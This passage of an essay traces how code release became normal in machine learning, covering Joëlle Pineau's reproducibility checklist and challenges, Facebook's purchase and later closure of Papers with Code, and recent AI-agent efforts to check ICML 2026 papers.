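Software may be able to find some of these faults before release. Li and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and repositories, but not the complaints, and asked them to identify likely problems without running any code. For 89.7% of the ICLR 2026 papers, at least one of the best agent's top ten warnings was related to a real complaint. The agent cost an average of $1.26 per run. It identified substantially the same problem for 59.7% of the papers, so authors would still have to find many of the faults themselves.

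Volunteers have also used agents to try to reproduce the major claims of every paper at ICML 2026, the aim given in Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers over 19 days, compared with the 173 papers that volunteers signed up to reproduce for the NeurIPS 2019 challenge. Automated judges confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers, but all of the claims in only 266, about 12%. In 23%, at least one claim was found to be false or contested.

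Those results include papers with missing code or data, and some teams ran experiments at a smaller scale than the original, so a failure to confirm a claim doesn't mean the claim was wrong. Independent teams also reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

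## How did code release become normal, and how much of that was Pineau's doing?

Releasing code was becoming more common before Pineau's NeurIPS programme began. In her December 2019 post for Meta AI, she cited a 2018 survey of 400 algorithms presented at leading AI conferences, of which only 6% came with code. At NeurIPS 2018, close to half of the final papers included code. The two counts cover different conferences, but the wide gap suggests that code release was increasing before NeurIPS or ICML had a policy on it.

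From October 2020, an arXiv page could link to a paper's code through Papers with Code. Researchers often post papers on arXiv months before a conference accepts them, and some papers never go to a conference. Readers could now find code for papers that no conference policy covered, though arXiv did not require authors to supply any.

Färber and Lamprecht (2023), in *Linked Papers With Code*, converted the Papers with Code database into a form that other research databases could link to. They counted 376,557 papers in June 2023, about 21 times the number at the time of the sale. CodeSOTA's figure of 79,817 papers at the site's peak must therefore refer to something narrower, probably papers with a link to code.

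Many of those papers had no code. The database held 153,476 repositories, enough for 41% of the papers at one repository each. This is only a rough guide, because some papers have several repositories and some repositories serve several papers. Only 13,289 papers, under 4%, had results on a leaderboard.

The latest figures, from Coakley and colleagues, imply that between 64% and 73% of empirical papers at five conferences in 2024 had open code. The exact share depends on how many released code without data. NeurIPS had already reported 74.4% for 2019, but that figure relied on authors' own answers, and the mix of conferences was different. The two estimates therefore don't show a decline, but they give no sign of a large rise after 2019 either.

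### What a link to code guarantees

The code that a paper links to may be incomplete. In the Papers with Code team's sample, fewer than one repository in ten had all five checklist items, and some of the repositories that Hicsonmez and his co-authors examined had no code.

NeurIPS and ICML don't generally require code for acceptance either. In its 2026 author instructions, ICML encourages authors to submit code and says that its easy availability will be "taken into account in the decision-making process". The 2019 policy, which Pineau and colleagues reprint, contains the same sentence, except that ICML then "highly" encouraged code. ICML doesn't specify how much weight code should carry, and it lets reviewers decide whether to open the files. A paper without code might lose out in a close decision but could still be accepted. NeurIPS has a similar policy.

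For accepted papers, ICML keeps the rough early code uploaded for review, but not the tidied version that most readers would want. Authors must remove their names from code that they submit for review. They can upload the code or link to an anonymous GitHub repository, which they must leave unchanged after the deadline. When ICML accepts a paper, it publishes whatever they submitted alongside the original manuscript. Uploaded code stays available even if the authors delete their own copy, but a link stops working if they delete the repository. Authors can't attach code to the camera-ready version, so if they want to refer to code there, they have to find an archive for it themselves.

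Hugging Face has taken over some of the work of connecting papers to code. Its *Instructions & Tutorial for Authors* for ICML 2026 has a table with columns for each paper's code, model and data. On the same page, Hugging Face invites people and their AI agents to reproduce the papers and publish a log of each attempt, which combines the site's index with Pineau's Reproducibility Challenge.

Taylor, the co-founder of Papers with Code, told the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the open-source world now focused more on model weights than on code. He wondered whether the weights of Llama 3, one of Meta's language models, were more useful than all the code for training it. Lambert thought the training code would be more useful, and complained that many groups release only the code for evaluating their models.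 A count of papers that link to code would include such a release, although nobody could use it to repeat the training.

### Who did what

*Nature* interviewed Pineau in December 2019 and described her as "spearheading a movement" to get AI researchers to open up their methods and code, according to McGill University's *This AI researcher is trying to ward off a reproducibility crisis* (2019). She led several parts of that movement, but other people were responsible for some of the most important ones.

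| Step | Who did it | Pineau's part |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with Code website, 2018 | Stojnic and Taylor | No known part |
| ML Reproducibility Checklist, 2018 | Pineau | Author |
| NeurIPS code submission policy, 2019 | Programme chairs drafted it and the board approved it | Studied and defended it as reproducibility co-chair |
| Reproducibility Challenges, 2018 and 2019 | Pineau, Sinha and others | Leading organiser |
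| Purchase of Papers with Code, 2019 | Facebook | No documented part |
| ML Code Completeness Checklist, 2020 | Papers with Code team | Her checklist came first |

Pineau's clearest claim is to the ML Reproducibility Checklist, although she wrote only that she "helped introduce" it. She and her colleagues acknowledge that it drew heavily on a checklist *Nature* used for life-science papers. Medicine had used such checklists for years, with some evidence that they made reports of clinical trials more complete. Pineau's contribution was to work out what machine-learning authors were leaving out, turn that into questions, and get a major conference to use them.

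The code policy is the step most directly connected to the rise in links, and the programme chairs drafted it. Pineau may have advised them, but she doesn't say so in her own report. The report also includes thanks to the NeurIPS board and the general chair, Hanna Wallach, without whose courage "none of this work would have been possible". Such thanks are partly a courtesy, but a reproducibility chair could hardly have imposed a compulsory form on 6,743 submissions without the support of the board and the general chair.

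The Reproducibility Challenge also depended on many other people. In the NeurIPS 2019 round, participation was highest at universities where a professor had made the challenge a course project, such as McGill, KTH in Sweden, Brown in the United States and IIT Roorkee in India. NeurIPS reviewers then assessed 84 reports, up from 26 in the previous round.

Pineau seems to have stepped back a little by the next round. She was first author of the editorial on the ICLR 2019 challenge, but *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2020* (Sinha, Dodge and colleagues, 2021) lists her last, the place that usually goes to a senior researcher who guided the work. Stojnic is listed just before her, so at least one founder of Papers with Code was involved in the 2020 challenge. The 2021 editorial's public record lists its six authors but not their roles, and it doesn't show whether Papers with Code hosted the event.

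The link between the two checklists is looser than Facebook AI suggested in April 2020, when it wrote that the five-item list "builds on" Pineau's. The company had an interest in presenting its new team and its research chief as part of one effort. Pineau's list does ask for code and its dependencies, but the team chose its five items by studying popular repositories. Still, the two groups were exchanging ideas, since Stojnic commented on an early draft of Pineau's NeurIPS report.

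### Did her programme cause the rise?

The purchase can't explain the jump at NeurIPS. Authors had to supply their code by 27 October 2019, and Facebook became the majority owner of Papers with Code on 13 December. The website could have contributed, since it had been running for more than a year and gave authors who released code more visibility. But Stojnic and Taylor, who were still independent, would deserve the credit for that.

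ICML offers a rough comparison. Under its own policy, which lacked NeurIPS's compulsory checklist, 67% of its 2019 papers came with code. NeurIPS reached 74.4% a few months later, up around 25 percentage points from the previous year. If NeurIPS would otherwise have roughly matched ICML, its stronger programme added about seven of those points, or about ten using the lower ICML figure of 64%.

This calculation could be wrong in either direction. NeurIPS had a later deadline, so some of the extra points may come from an existing trend. But many researchers submit to both conferences, and Pineau's 2018 talk and earlier challenges may have encouraged ICML authors to share their code. The comparison also can't separate the effect of her checklist from that of the programme chairs' policy.

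NeurIPS first tried the checklist on the camera-ready versions of its 2018 papers, due in January 2019, and changed it only slightly afterwards. No more than half of those papers had code, so the checklist by itself did not produce anything like the 2019 figure. This was a weak test, though, because authors saw the checklist only when their papers were nearly finished. In 2019 they had to answer it in May, five months before the code was due.

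MIT Technology Review's *The biggest AI conference is trying to fix the field's reproducibility crisis* reports that Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, expected the NeurIPS programme to have a "knock-on effect" on the rest of the field. Pineau and Sinha planned to repeat the programme at ICML 2020 and NeurIPS 2020, and noted that other conferences were exploring versions of it. Checklists did spread, including to the language-processing conferences that Magnusson and colleagues studied. But ICML's code policy is almost the same now as it was before the NeurIPS programme had any results, so the programme's influence is easier to see in checklists than in code policies.

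### Her part in the purchase

No public source shows that Pineau proposed the purchase or decided on it. Taylor gave Lambert the most direct account of the sale, crediting Facebook's PyTorch team and not mentioning Pineau. He said that he and Stojnic were in touch with people on the team who shared their interest in promoting open-source software, and he named "Soumith" and "Joe". Selling was a "tough decision", he said, but the founders wanted to work more closely with the team, and "that got us into Meta".

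Other evidence supports him. Pineau's post of 9 December 2019, four days before the purchase, mentions that PyTorch Hub, a collection of trained models, was already integrated with Papers with Code, so the two teams were working together before the sale. The account by jeffreysmith, the Hacker News user who wrote that he acquired the site, also fits, because the Jeff Smith who worked at Meta co-wrote a paper on PyTorch.

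In the same post, Pineau recommended sotabench, the company's service for checking results, as one of several useful new tools. This is the closest thing to evidence of her involvement, but it is weak, because a researcher who had just spent a year on reproducibility would have had good reason to recommend sotabench anyway. On the day of the purchase, she was presenting the NeurIPS results at a workshop in Vancouver, and her slides list her next steps without mentioning the site.

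Facebook drew little attention to the deal at the time. Facebook AI's review of its 2019 work (Facebook AI, 2020) included Pineau's post on reproducibility but left out the purchase, which was less than a month old.

### The case for a larger role

Pineau co-led the laboratory that the team joined, and much of a research manager's work leaves no public record. She could have argued for the purchase or protected the team's budget afterwards. Taylor recalled that he and Stojnic at first continued to develop the site at Facebook, so someone was willing to fund it.

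Taylor also recalled that "leadership" stopped them from hosting models because it worried about legal risk to Facebook. The founders had wanted to host models from the start and regarded Hugging Face as a competitor. The decision left a large opening for Hugging Face, which eventually took over the site's address. Taylor doesn't name the people who refused, but if Pineau deserves credit for supporting the site because she was one of the laboratory's leaders, she may also share responsibility for this decision.

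The better argument for giving her more credit is that she helped persuade people. In the *Nature* interview, excerpted in JPT's *This AI Researcher Is Trying To Ward Off a Reproducibility Crisis*, she says she came to the subject "by accident", through her students' trouble with other people's results. Many newcomers were entering the field, and she wanted to stop bad practice "before it becomes the norm". Few people were better placed to make this case, because she had seen the problem as a professor and held a senior job at one of the companies whose researchers were reluctant to share code.

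She was also careful not to ask companies for too much. "No one is demanding that a company release all its proprietary code and data," she wrote in the 2019 post. This probably made the programme easier to accept, and it helps explain why releasing code is still expected rather than required.

Later, while still at Meta, Pineau gave a business reason for openness. She said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Me, Myself, and AI Episode 908* that a product's power comes from the people who use it, not from "a secret sauce about AI". This argument is convincing for Facebook, which earns its money from a huge audience and can afford to give its methods away. It is less convincing for a company that sells access to its models, because a rival with the same methods could sell much the same thing.

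### After Meta

Pineau became head of Meta's AI research division in 2023. On 1 April 2025 she announced that she was leaving. The Associated Press report in Fortune, *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025), tied her reputation as the face of Meta's open-source approach mainly to Llama. Her last day was to be 30 May, according to Silicon UK's *Meta AI Head Announces Departure*. Papers with Code closed about eight weeks after that date.

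She had therefore left by the time the site went offline, and no public evidence connects her departure with the closure. But some of the neglect that jeffreysmith described may well have happened while she was in charge of the division. He gave no dates, but a site rarely deteriorates that much in eight weeks. Taylor's interview suggests one cause of the neglect. He and Stojnic, who cared most about the site, came to believe that large language models would matter more and moved into research on them.

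In her farewell message, quoted in TipRanks' *Meta AI research head confirms exit*, Pineau wrote that she joined in 2017 with the goal of "solving AI and open-sourcing our research". She named eight projects as household names at Meta, including PyTorch and Llama but not Papers with Code. However, she was listing work that Meta's product teams used, and she made clear that the list was incomplete.

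At Cohere she has continued to work on openness. The Logic's *Pineau joins Cohere* reported that she would also oversee Cohere Labs, a non-profit arm that publishes much of its work as open source. The University of Ottawa gave her an honorary doctorate in 2026, and its *Joëlle Pineau* page calls her an "influential voice on reproducibility". The word "voice" seems about right for this part of her career, though descriptions of honorary degree recipients are usually generous.

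TIME included Pineau in its 2026 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Its profile, *Joëlle Pineau* (2026), credits her with helping to position Cohere's business product, North, as a more open alternative to those of the big American companies, and says that she has advocated for open science and AI sovereignty (control over the AI one depends on) throughout her career. It quotes her warning businesses about relying on a model in someone else's cloud, because "suddenly a critical part of your infrastructure gets shut off". Users of Papers with Code had a similar experience the year before, when the site was shut down. The profile doesn't mention the site, the NeurIPS programme or either checklist, but it is a short piece about her current job, so the omission is weak evidence about how much her earlier work mattered.
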